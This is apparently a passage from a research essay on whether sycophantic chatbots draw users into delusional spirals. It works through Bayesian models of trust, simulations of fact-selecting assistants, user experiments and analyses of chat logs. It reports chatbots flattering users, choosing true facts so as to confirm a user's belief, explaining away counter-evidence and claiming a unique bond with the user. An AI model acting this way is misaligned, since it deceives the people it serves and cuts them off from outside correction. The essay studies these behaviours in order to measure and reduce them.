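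John ends up there only because he thinks the source might be systematically wrong. If the worst he could imagine were a source no more reliable than a coin toss, each repetition would move him at least slightly towards the claim. So it matters a great deal whether Dana suspects that seismologists don't understand her idea or that they are trying to suppress it.

The timing of the criticism can also matter. If the seismologist had given his verdict on the first evening, Dana's credence would have fallen from 0.10 to 0.05, and her trust in him would have risen to 0.62. The same weeks of praise would then have raised her credence to 0.89, the same as when his verdict comes last, but her trust in him would still be 0.62 instead of 0.22. If he then ran a separate test and rejected the formula again, her credence would fall to 0.73, compared with 0.85 if his first verdict had come after the praise.

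This holds only for someone who revises her opinions with each new report and never revisits the old ones. Merdes and colleagues explain that an ideal reasoner would reconsider all the reports together each time a new one came in, so their order would not matter, and she would reach 0.82 after the second rejection either way. They doubt that real people can do this, because it requires remembering every report and redoing the calculation each time. If they are right, an outside source helps more early in a conversation than late, even if the user keeps the same belief for a while afterward.

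### What a tenth critic adds

More critics would help separate the two explanations. Suppose Dana thinks seismologists are either each right 90% of the time, making mistakes independently, or all useless on this subject, and she again gives even odds. The effect of more critics then depends on whether she thinks useless seismologists would guess or would be closed-minded and reject every outsider's formula, good or bad.

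| Seismologists who reject the formula | Credence, if useless ones guess | Trust, if useless ones guess | Credence, if useless ones always reject | Trust, if useless ones always reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

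After one rejection, the two Danas are hard to tell apart. After ten, the Dana who thinks useless seismologists guess has abandoned the formula, because guessers are unlikely to all agree by luck, so their agreement eventually restores her trust. The Dana who thinks useless seismologists always reject is about as sure of the formula as ever, since she expected them to agree. Her credence even slowly rises again after the second rejection, because reliable seismologists would occasionally accept a bad formula by mistake, but closed-minded ones never would.

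The Dana who suspects that experts are closed-minded is in an echo chamber, or well on the way to one. She began with the same even odds as the other Dana and differs only in her theory of why experts say no. An assistant can supply that theory in one sentence, as it did when it warned her that specialists resist ideas from outside their field.

By the same calculation, showing Dana that seismologists had accepted a sound formula from another amateur would work better than an eleventh refutation. It would rule out the possibility that they always reject amateurs' formulas. In the model, this would fully restore her trust, and a single rejection would take her to 0.68, which ten rejections had failed to do. A real believer might call the acceptance a fluke or a publicity exercise. But unlike further tests of the formula, it would at least address the belief that lets her dismiss the rejections.

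### Reasonable people who move apart

Psychologists call it belief polarisation when two people see the same evidence and change their beliefs in opposite directions. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argued in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that this can follow from ordinary probability theory, though many had taken it as proof of irrationality. In their example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is ahead. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is.

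Jern and colleagues worked out when two people's beliefs can move apart even though they agree on how everything in a situation is connected. Some factor besides the claim has to affect the evidence, and the two people have to disagree about that factor. Here the factor is who has the white pieces, and in Dana's case it is the source's honesty or competence. When the researchers set the probabilities at random, beliefs moved apart in about 5% to 12% of trials, depending on the set-up.

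Henderson and Gebharter (2021), in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, asked how differences in trust alone affect people's beliefs. In the Bovens and Hartmann model, two people who differ only in how strongly they believe a claim will never move in opposite directions on it, but people who trust different sources can do so when the evidence is mixed, even if they start with the same credence. Suppose Dana and her sister both start at 0.5, and both hear the assistant praise the formula and the seismologist reject it. Dana thinks the assistant is right 90% of the time and the seismologist 60%, so she ends at 0.86. Her sister reverses the two figures and ends at 0.14. Neither has made an error in reasoning, and an outsider could not tell from their answers alone which sister was right about whom to trust more.

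The best-known experiment on polarisation fits this account less well than it might seem to. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Both groups became more convinced of their original views. Jern and colleagues show that this could be rational if, for example, each participant believed that most experts disagreed with them and that researchers tend to find what they expect. A supporter could then dismiss the unwelcome study as biased, and under Jern and colleagues' chosen probabilities her confidence would rise from 0.80 to about 0.88. They don't claim that participants thought this, only that the results can't rule it out. Henderson and Gebharter doubt that their own model explains the experiment, since participants read both studies on similar cards and had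 no prior reason to trust one source more than the other. They also cite later work in which only some participants polarised, and rather infrequently.

In *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) fitted networks of this kind to experimental data on climate change to help identify which factors make people's views diverge. This is more informative than showing that some set of assumptions could produce the result, which is nearly always possible with enough adjustable numbers, as Dana's formula shows.

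Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018) found that simulated groups of Bayesian agents polarised under a broad range of conditions. According to Olsson, they blamed this on the models leaving out a requirement of rationality, that an agent who meets disagreement should also trust its own inquiries less. Olsson replies that the agents polarise even when they make no inquiries and only talk to each other, so this omission can't be the root cause.

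If Dana trusts the assistant more than the seismologist, a disagreement between them lowers her trust in both, but her trust in the assistant falls less. Suppose she starts out thinking the formula has a 50% chance of being right, and is 90% sure that the assistant is a reliable source but only 50% sure that the seismologist is. (A reliable source is again right 90% of the time, and an unreliable one guesses.) The assistant then praises the formula and the seismologist rejects it. Her trust in the assistant falls from 0.90 to 0.86, and her trust in the seismologist falls from 0.50 to 0.30. She attributes the disagreement mostly to the source she trusted less, so the trust gap widens from 0.40 to 0.56 even though no one has discredited either source.

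Even if this way of judging sources is coherent, it doesn't seem to work very well. Merdes and colleagues simulated agents who received ten reports from one source and adjusted their trust after each. Agents who started with no idea whether the claim was true were hardly more accurate than agents who never changed their trust. Those who began with good reason to be nearly certain almost ignored the reports. The alternative is to score a source against what actually happened, as doctors can with a pregnancy test and Dana could with earthquakes.

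This model can also justify only so much distrust. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst objects that real beliefs often shift in predictable ways, which standard Bayesian beliefs cannot do from the believer's own point of view. The same rule applies to Dana's trust in the seismologist, which is also a belief. Before she hears his verdict, she thinks there is a 32% chance that he will reject the formula, which would lower her trust to 0.22, and a 68% chance that he will accept it, which would raise her trust to 0.63. The weighted average is 0.50, which is where she started. If she already knew that he would reject it, hearing him do so should not change her trust. So if users grow more hostile to experts with every rejection they saw coming, rational discounting is not the cause.

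### Measurements that could separate the explanations

The most direct measurement is how much a user's belief changes after she sees good contrary evidence. A large drop in confidence favours a bubble, while no change or a rise favours an echo chamber, provided she understood the evidence and would have accepted it from someone she trusted. A small drop is ambiguous, because a confident user with no prior distrust of experts will also show one. The size of the drop can also mislead because it depends on how confident the user was at the start. Three users who all think a critic is right 90% of the time will fall by 0.40 if they start at 0.50, by 0.27 if they start at 0.95, and by only 0.07 if they start at 0.99. Researchers should therefore compare the odds before and after, which fall by a factor of nine in all three cases. They should also vary the number of independent critics, since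 a user who is merely unsure of experts will start to change her mind as more critics disagree with her. They need to measure her belief before she goes back to the assistant to discuss the evidence.

A cleaner experiment would show users an identically worded refutation, randomly attributed to either the assistant or a seismologist. If users accept it from the assistant but not from the seismologist, the trust gap explains the belief. If they accept it from either, they were probably just missing the information. If they reject it from both, distrust of outsiders is not enough to explain the belief, and motivated reasoning or illness becomes more likely.

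Flattery complicates this comparison, because criticism from a habitual flatterer is unusual and so deserves extra weight. Suppose there is an even chance that a source is perfectly reliable. If it guesses when it isn't reliable, its criticism should divide a user's odds that a formula is right by 3. If it praises nine formulas in ten when it isn't reliable, its criticism should divide those odds by 11, while its praise should only about double them. A user who knows the assistant flatters could therefore be more swayed by its criticism than by a seismologist's, without trusting it too much. Swapping the names on favourable evidence as well would separate the two cases. A user with a trust gap will give evidence extra weight under the assistant's name whether it is favourable or not, whereas one who knows about the flattery will discount the assistant's praise.

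The experiment could also vary whether users see a verdict or the data behind it. Dana might refuse to take a seismologist's word but agree to check forty dates herself. That would suggest she distrusts his judgement rather than his honesty, though she would still be relying on seismologists for the list of earthquakes. Nguyen argues that almost all "neutral" evidence reaches people through a long chain of trust, so giving users the data doesn't remove trust from the experiment.

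Researchers could also measure trust in outsiders before and after a period of chatbot use. In a bubble, a user's trust in seismologists should stay the same through weeks of conversation until she learns that they disagree with her. If it falls earlier, something in the conversation has discredited them, and the transcript may show what. The second measurement has to come before the refutation, or a drop like Dana's, from 0.50 to 0.22, could be wrongly attributed to the assistant when it was her response to the critic. Even asking "Do you trust seismologists?" might remind her of a disagreement she already suspects. Researchers would also need to assign people to chatbot use at random, since people who already distrust experts may be keener on chatbots. And they should ask about trust in the assistant separately, so that they don't mistake growing admiration for the assistant for distrust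 of outsiders.

Distrust that spreads to other subjects is a warning sign of an echo chamber, but it could also begin with an honest disagreement. If Dana stops believing seismologists about building codes too, that looks worse than a quarrel over one formula. However, Stockholm University's *Polarization* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which the way people filter their sources quickly divides a population into two camps that disagree on almost everything. The researchers offer this model as an alternative to explanations based on group identity and distrust of the other side.

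Finally, before Dana hears any verdict, researchers could ask her who could settle whether the formula works and what result would change her mind, and then have that person run the test. Someone in a bubble should be able to name an outsider and should largely accept the result. Someone in an echo chamber may refuse to name anyone but the assistant, or may name a respected expert and stop trusting him as soon as he disagrees.

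Some loss of trust is reasonable even here. Suppose Dana is 90% sure that her chosen judge is reliable, meaning right nine times in ten, and thinks he would otherwise be guessing. His rejection should then lower her credence from 0.95 to 0.76 and her trust in him from 0.90 to 0.72, which is not enough to conclude that he is a fraud. Her choice of judge can also mislead, because she may pick someone she expects to agree with her, or name a professor because that seems the respectable answer. One safeguard is calibration, a strategy that Bovens and Hartmann analyse for doubtful instruments. Dana could first give her judge several formulas whose worth she already knows, some sound and some useless, and see whether he can tell them apart. If he can, and she still dismisses his verdict on her own formula, it is hard to attribute her resistance to missing information or to reasonable doubts about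 a stranger.

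## How selected evidence moves belief without any distrust

A steady supply of evidence for her formula could make Dana almost certain of it, even if she trusted seismologists as much as ever. Chandra and colleagues make the clearest case for this, because their simulated users reason perfectly, don't distrust experts and have no preferred answer. If even these users can become certain of something false, real users could too, without distrust, wishful thinking or illness.

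### One round of conversation

The simulation is about a single false claim, which in Dana's case would be that her formula works. The user starts undecided, with a credence of 0.5. Each round has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her credence. At a credence of 0.7, she speaks up for the formula in seven rounds out of ten and doubts it aloud in the other three.
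2. The assistant privately gathers two facts. For Dana, these might be two recent earthquakes, each of which either fits the formula or misses it. An earthquake fits with probability 3/5 if the formula works and 2/5 if it doesn't, and she knows these figures.
3. The assistant tells her about one of the two.
4. She revises her credence by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Sycophancy enters at the third step. In a share of rounds, called the sycophancy rate, the assistant gives whichever reply will most raise her credence in the opinion she has just voiced. In the rest, it is impartial and picks a fact at random. Even when sycophantic, it isn't promoting a particular opinion and would support whichever one she voiced.

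Chandra and colleagues varied the rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each step. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99% confident of the false claim.

They also varied the assistant and the user. Some assistants could invent supporting facts, while others could only choose among true ones. A naive user took the assistant to be impartial. An informed user knew that it might be sycophantic but not how often, so she estimated the rate as she went.

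| Sycophantic replies | User | How often users spiralled |
|---|---|---|
| May be invented | Naive | Almost never at a rate of 0, rising to half of all conversations at a rate of 1 |
| Always true | Naive | Less often, but still significantly more than with an impartial assistant, even at a rate of 0.1 |
| May be invented | Informed | Much less often; significantly above the impartial level only at rates from 0.1 to 0.5 |
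| Always true | Informed | Less often than naive users; significantly above the impartial level from a rate of 0.2 upwards |

The figure in the first row is one half because, at a rate of 1, every reply supports whatever the user has just said and no real fact reaches her, so her first few remarks determine whether she ends up believing the truth or the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues also tried an assistant that invented facts at random, without regard to her opinion. With naive users, it caused fewer spirals than the assistant that catered to the user at every rate above zero, so catering to the user does harm beyond that of false statements.

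For informed users, a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth was more dangerous than one that lied. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because choosing among true facts leaves a fainter statistical pattern, while users soon detect a chatbot that invents support every time.

Still, the informed users' rates are low, as probability theory requires. If a user reasons correctly and has an accurate idea of the range of assistants she might be talking to, evidence can take her from even odds to 99 to 1 in favour of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over those assistants. An impartial assistant could do the same by bad luck in about 0.8% of conversations. The alarming rates are for the naive user, who reasons correctly but from a mistaken picture of the assistant. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter when a billion people use chatbots.

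### The factual sycophant by hand

A factual sycophant is an assistant that says only true things but picks the ones that support the user's view. Dana's formula is worthless, so each earthquake fits it with probability 2/5, and an impartial assistant would report a fit 40% of the time. If Dana has just said that the formula works, a factual sycophant reports a fit whenever it has one. The chance that neither earthquake fits is 3/5 × 3/5, or 0.36, so the sycophant reports a fit 64% of the time.

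A naive Dana treats each report as a random draw. A fit is 1.5 times as probable if the formula works, so it multiplies her odds by 1.5, and a miss divides them by 1.5. The change in her odds therefore depends only on how many more fits than misses she sees. A surplus of twelve fits multiplies her odds by about 130, which raises her belief from 0.50 to just over 0.99. If she spoke up for the formula every time, she would reach that surplus in about 43 rounds.

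But she doesn't speak up for it every time. When she voices a doubt, the assistant looks for a miss instead, and it reports a fit only if both earthquakes fit, which happens 16% of the time. At a credence of c, her overall chance of hearing about a fit is therefore

0.64 × c + 0.16 × (1 − c)

At a credence of 0.5 this comes to 40%, the same as with an impartial assistant. It passes 50% when her credence passes about 0.71, and from there the conversation tends to push her further into the error instead of towards the truth, as it does at lower credences. Three fits in a row at the start would take her from 0.50 to 0.77. With no time limit and an assistant that was sycophantic in every round, about 15% of naive users would reach 99% confidence in the false claim, even though every fact they heard was true.

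Now suppose Dana knows exactly how the assistant chooses. After she has praised the formula, she expects to hear about a fit 84% of the time if the formula works and 64% of the time if it doesn't, so a fit multiplies her odds by only 0.84/0.64, or about 1.31. The assistant reports a miss only when both earthquakes missed, which is much more likely if the formula is worthless, so a miss divides her odds by 2.25. Over 100 such rounds, with 64 fits and 36 misses, her odds would shrink by a factor of more than 100,000. The same number of impartial reports would typically shrink them by a factor of about 3,300. She learns faster from the flattering assistant because she can infer something about both earthquakes from its choice.

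The two Danas hear the same facts and have the same opinion of seismologists. The only difference is that the naive one doesn't know how the assistant chose what to tell her. The informed users in the simulation are in between, since they know the assistant may be selecting facts but have to guess how often.

### Adding an outside source

The simulation contains only a user and an assistant, so its users never encounter an outside source, such as a seismologist, whom they could dismiss. It therefore shows that a spiral can occur without distrust of outside sources, but it can't show that distrust is absent from real spirals.

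Suppose a seismologist disagrees with naive Dana when she has reached 0.99, and she thinks he is right 90% of the time. His verdict divides her odds by nine, which leaves her at 0.92. A second, independent seismologist who agreed with him would take her to 0.55. If she goes back to the assistant at 0.92, she is still above 0.71, so its selected facts will tend to raise her belief again. At 0.55, the same factual sycophant will tend to move her towards the truth. So a user who relapses after a correction may trust the critic completely but have needed to hear from a second one.

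*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) presents a related model in which the assistant also fetches evidence from the internet. The user's belief tends to settle back towards her original leaning, while flattery pushes it further in the direction it already leans. The strength of this push is how much the assistant echoes her multiplied by how much she likes being flattered. Past a certain strength, her belief has two stable states, one realistic and one delusional. Strong, authentic evidence can move her from one to the other, but weak evidence can't. If the assistant selects evidence to match her belief, that evidence only adds to the push.

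The model multiplies each piece of evidence by the weight the user gives its source, and this weight stays fixed. If the weight is zero, even the best evidence has no effect. If it is negative, stronger evidence pushes her deeper into the delusion. The hopeful result in Ghosh and colleagues therefore applies to a user in an epistemic bubble, who still gives outside sources some positive weight. The equations don't describe how a user might lose or regain trust in those sources.

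### Guessing a rule from chosen examples

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar mechanism on people. In their theory, a sycophantic assistant responds to a user's hypothesis with examples that the hypothesis would predict, and the user mistakes these for independent evidence. They prove that a population of ideal reasoners makes no progress toward the truth, because each hypothesis is, averaged over all users, as probable after the reply as before it. But each individual becomes steadily surer of the hypothesis she started with.

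The experiment used an adapted version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. An AI agent running on GPT-5.1 showed 557 participants the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the rule behind them. The participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, saw another sequence and guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "increases by 2" and then sees 8, 10, 12 has seen a true example of the rule that also fits their wrong guess.

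The researchers assigned participants to five versions of the agent. When the agent showed random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 14.1% when it chose sequences that contradicted their guess and 8.4% when it chose sequences that confirmed it. When the agent was told to validate people enthusiastically, but not which sequences to show, 11.8% found the rule. GPT-5.1 with no special instructions had the lowest rate, 5.9%. The gap between this default version and the random one is far too large to be chance, but the gap between the confirming and contradicting versions is not statistically significant.

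Confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming agent and by 5.4 points with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the contradicting agent and by 56.8 points with random sequences. When the examples stopped fitting their guesses, these participants became less confident in them and didn't dispute the source. The 56.8-point figure may be slightly off, because 16.1% of the random group never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group.

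This is good evidence that a chatbot can mislead people by selecting what they see, without flattery or false statements. It is weaker evidence about Dana, because people care little about a number puzzle and the experiment took only about five minutes. The contrary examples also came from the agent the participants were already relying on, whereas an outside source would have had to compete with that agent.

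### What makes an assistant more agreeable

How much this matters depends on how often assistants choose their replies to suit the user. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fanous and others that puts the rate at 50% to 70% for leading models. That estimate is probably too high for false claims, since Batista and Griffiths report that the models in the Fanous study switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

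How often a model agrees with a user without good reason also depends on the text in its context. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement and counted only agreement that the user's claim didn't deserve. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference.

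Length alone did not have this effect. A long run of unrelated questions about mathematics, science and coding lowered undeserved agreement by about 1.5 points, while a long personal conversation raised it by around 2, even when the conversation belonged to a different person. Jain and colleagues found large effects from memory profiles but much smaller ones, of 2 to 12 points, from the raw conversations in the same three models. But three of the models they tested also became more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points, after long conversations that contained nothing about the user. The two studies conflict on the effect of length, perhaps because Jain and colleagues asked about personal conflicts and used ChatGPT-generated conversations about facts and writing tasks as filler, rather than technical questions. Both studies suggest that a short summary of who Dana is could do more harm than three weeks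 of transcript.

Jain and colleagues also measured behavior closer to that of the factual sycophant. They had two models explain US policies and asked students how well each explanation matched their own politics. Access to a student's chat history improved the match only if the model could work out the student's views from it. When a model did so very accurately, the match rose by between a quarter and half a point on a four-point scale. An explanation can lean toward a reader's politics without containing any error or explicitly agreeing with anyone.

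The number of turns seems to matter when users press a claim. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that when users offered no evidence, models gave in 2% of the time in single messages and 8.7% of the time over several turns. It also found that fake sources made the models more likely to give in to a single message but less likely to do so in a longer exchange. In the logs of 19 severe cases that Mehta and colleagues studied, the chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs, so the users were hearing the delusion more often than they were stating it.

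Users who seem unwilling to hear disagreement get less of it. When given no profile, the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested gave undeserved agreement to 34% of messages that signalled a closed mind and 14% of those that signalled an open one. Distrust can therefore cause missing information, even within the conversation. If Dana starts to sound impatient with critics, the assistant may stop telling her what they think.

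Bhattacharjee and colleagues also weaken the idea that human raters simply teach models to flatter. In three large sets of human ratings, raters preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. Automated judges may be another cause. When the researchers asked a Claude model for a rubric to grade supportiveness, the rubric it wrote penalised replies that "challenge the user's position". A small model trained on 20 such rubrics gave undeserved agreement about 3 points more often than the same model trained on their opposites.

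*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports that models revise their answers in response to outside sources as well as users, and more so when the source looks well supported. On this view, sycophancy is a useful habit that gives one person's word too much weight, so a remedy might not have to remove the habit entirely. A good document in the conversation might outweigh Dana's claims, provided that a real retrieval system finds it.

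### How far people's opinions move

The evidence so far suggests that a one-sided assistant could change an unsuspecting user's beliefs a lot, but experiments on real conversations mostly find that people's beliefs don't change very much.

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had people debate a controversial topic for at least ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the opposite side. The participants moved by 0.87 points on a five-point scale, hardly more than the 0.75 points of a control group that only read a statement. The chatbot moved by 1.19 points, or by 1.48 when given the participant's background, and most of that movement brought it closer to the human. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but greatly underestimated by how much. Both sides changed position less often as the debate went on. An assistant might stop giving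 Dana an independent view in the same way, starting out sceptical and giving way a little each evening, while she thinks she has won over a critic.

Agreeableness doesn't reliably change minds either. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with a language model about feminism. Nearly all the conversations contained social sycophancy, which was associated with how people experienced the conversation but not with opinion change. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with chatbots that ranged from objective to strongly sycophantic. Their confidence rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the chatbots. Some of the confidence people gain from talking to a sycophantic chatbot may therefore come simply from discussing their opinions. Other results point the other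 way. For example, Rathje and colleagues, as cited by Batista and Griffiths, found that brief chats with sycophantic AI made attitudes more extreme.

The most serious challenge comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised favouring the participant's leaning. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the conversations would move people further apart.

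A second version of the chatbot, instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning, raised the supporting share to 77%. People then no longer converged, but they didn't move apart either. So sycophancy does push people towards their first inclination, but the useful information in the ordinary chatbot's replies outweighed that push. The ordinary chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

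Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery and allow for it. The factual sycophant simulation shows how this could work. A naive user moves further in her own direction whenever more than half of what she hears supports it, while a user who knows the selection rule does so only when that share is above about 75%. Participants moved against their leaning when the share was 62% and hardly moved when it was 77%, much as the informed user would. The close match is partly luck, because the simulation's probabilities are arbitrary, but the naive model clearly describes these participants poorly. Those who used AI at least weekly were pulled further from their first leaning than those who used it less, which also suggests that people learn to discount the flattery.

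Assistants don't seem to be getting more one-sided. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including some that were leading products in September 2026. Each model favoured the user's leaning on average, but about three-quarters did so less than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. This bias has shown no upward trend since 2024.

These results make it unlikely that the average user is drifting into delusion, but they apply less well to Dana. The participants had a mild leaning on a problem they had just encountered and talked about it for three minutes. Dana has spent weeks on her own idea with an assistant that remembers her and selects facts about a formula nobody else has tested. If 38% of what it told her had counted against the formula, she might well have given it up by now. In the severe logs, the chatbots' earlier endorsements made further ones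 more likely, so the share of contrary evidence she sees may shrink as she comes to need it more. No experiment has yet followed ordinary users long enough to see whether they keep correcting for the flattery.

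## What chat logs show about the treatment of outside sources

Selected facts alone could change Dana's beliefs a lot, even if the assistant never mentioned seismologists. But in severe cases, assistants may also have told users that their critics were fools or enemies. If they did, the messages should be in the chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* uses the largest set of logs from such cases, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Many of the 19 users came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and others had already appeared in press reports. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

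The researchers defined 28 behaviours, which they call codes, and had a language model score messages from 0 to 10 on each one. A message counted as showing a behaviour if its score reached a cutoff. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages scored as sycophantic, and more than 45% of user and chatbot messages combined showed signs of delusion. The delusion figure is broad because it includes talk of awakenings and souls as well as plainly impossible claims. One user supplied 31% of the messages, so the rates below are averages that weight each user equally.

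### Three behaviours that bear on outsiders

None of the 28 codes covers a chatbot disparaging a doctor, a relative or an expert, the behaviour that would matter most here, though three come close. The table's last column comes from a check in which three people judged 20 messages for each code.

| Code | Average rate | Users with at least five such messages | Flagged messages that most raters confirmed |
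|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot dismisses counter-evidence | 2.7% of chatbot messages | 16 of 19 | None flagged |
| Chatbot claims a unique connection | 7.7% of chatbot messages | 17 of 19 | 7 of 11 |
| User expresses isolation | 1.6% of user messages | 16 of 19 | 9 of 10 |

A chatbot counts as claiming a unique connection only if it compares itself favourably with other people. In one example, it promises to keep telling the user the truth "even if no one else listens". Such claims widen the trust gap by raising the user's opinion of the chatbot, without necessarily lowering their opinion of anyone else. If the assistant tells Dana that nobody understands her formula as well as it does, that gives her only a small reason to think that seismologists aren't listening. Since raters confirmed only seven of the eleven flagged messages, the true rate of these claims may be nearer 5% than 7.7%.

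The isolation code is the most reliable of the three, but it covers both people who say they feel alone and people who say they feel misunderstood. The researchers' example is someone who feels that no doctor is listening. A lonely user might welcome a doctor's opinion, which would suggest an epistemic bubble, but a user with a grievance against doctors may already be moving toward an echo chamber. The low rate is also weak evidence of how much company these users had, because even lonely people rarely mention their loneliness as often as once every fifty messages.

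Dismissing counter-evidence often involves no outside source. The definition covers excuses, shifting goalposts and cherry-picking, even when the chatbot itself raised the evidence. In the researchers' example, a user's method fails to find a factor on its first run, and the chatbot replies that they are still in the first phase of verification. Dana's assistant would do the same by telling her that a missed earthquake only showed the need for another term. Such replies protect the belief from the data without judging who can be trusted.

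### How far to trust the count of dismissed evidence

The 2.7% figure has also had almost no validation. For 16 of the 20 messages checked, all three raters agreed that the chatbot had not dismissed any evidence. For each of the other four, only one rater thought it had, so the check included no message in which a majority saw a dismissal.

Agreement between the raters was no better than chance. Any two of them gave the same answer about 87% of the time, but because nearly every answer was "no", people answering at random in the same proportions would agree about 88% of the time. Kappa, the usual statistic for agreement beyond chance, is therefore −0.07. The sample had too few examples of dismissed evidence to test whether people can recognise it. The language model flagged none of the 20 either, at the strict cutoff the researchers settled on, so the check can't show how often its flags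 are correct. The true rate could be well above or below 2.7%.

Jared Moore, who led the study, describes the behaviour more confidently than this check supports. In Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), he lists dismissing counter-evidence among the things chatbots do because of their training. *DelusionEval* provides better support. Eight researchers read candidate passages from the same logs and kept only those that showed the behaviour. They kept 49 passages of dismissed counter-evidence and 45 of claimed unique connection, each set drawn from 14 users. So chatbots did explain away contrary evidence for most of the people in this collection. How often they did so is still unknown, because the researchers selected passages that contained the behaviour.

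One user's story comes close to a textbook echo chamber. The user had been discussing whether the chatbot was conscious. When they brought it articles and accounts from personal contacts that suggested it was not, the chatbot dismissed this evidence. It also persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress", which is an example of evidential preemption.

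This user had outside evidence and brought it into the conversation, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. But this is the only one of the 19 case summaries in which a chatbot rejects evidence from outsiders. The summaries are only a few sentences long, so the others may leave out similar episodes.

### Replaying the conversations with other models

*DelusionEval* also shows how much the behaviour depends on the model. The researchers gave each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and scored that reply. They then moved on to the user's next message in the original transcript, so the model's replies did not affect the rest of the conversation. The table gives the share of replies showing each behaviour, in passages chosen because the original chatbot had shown it.

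| Model | Dismisses counter-evidence | Claims a unique connection |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 22.4% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 5.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.2% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6.9% | 25.2% |

GPT-4o had produced most of the original replies, but it did far better in the rerun. Part of the reason is that the researchers had picked out the worst passages, and a second attempt at those will usually look better. The rerun also lacked the stored memories and standing instructions that the original chatbots may have had. It is therefore fairest to compare newer models with GPT-4o's rerun, in the second row. GPT-5.4 almost never showed either behavior, while Grok 4.20 claimed a unique connection almost twice as often as GPT-4o did.

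All of these models have successors. The first column relies on the same automated scoring, so small differences there mean little, but scoring errors are unlikely to explain a fall from 13.4% to 0.9% in claims of a unique connection. Chatbots don't have to place themselves above everyone else in a user's life, even when the conversation so far encourages it.

Long conversations may weaken that restraint. The researchers put more of the original conversation in front of a passage. For every 100 extra messages, the group of behaviours that includes claims of a unique connection became about 6 percentage points more common, after allowing for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. The researchers found no clear change in the group that includes dismissed counter-evidence.

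### Outsiders as an audience

Chatbots in these logs also spoke well of outsiders, at least as people who would soon recognise the user's genius. On average, they claimed in 3.6% of their messages that other people admired the user or would come to. One chatbot predicted that the user would be interviewed, validated, "eventually trusted" and then heavily recruited. The code for such claims did no better in the check than the one for dismissed evidence, since raters confirmed neither of the two messages that the model flagged. But the logs do contain such messages, and they point away from an echo chamber, because people don't look forward to validation from those they consider liars.

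Some users acted on such hopes. Two of the 19 felt a need to take their discoveries to authorities. One of them, who believed they could see into the future, decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for it. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such episodes. Some had contacted outsiders, publicised their work or pursued patents.

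A person who writes to a space agency presumably thinks that its staff are competent and haven't heard the news yet. Someone in a bubble would behave this way, but so might someone who wants an institution's recognition without being willing to accept its verdict. Dana's letter to the geological survey could fit either case, and her reaction to the reply would be better evidence than the letter. A chatbot that has promised her admiration has also left her poorly prepared for a polite refusal. She will need an explanation, and she is likely to ask the chatbot for one.

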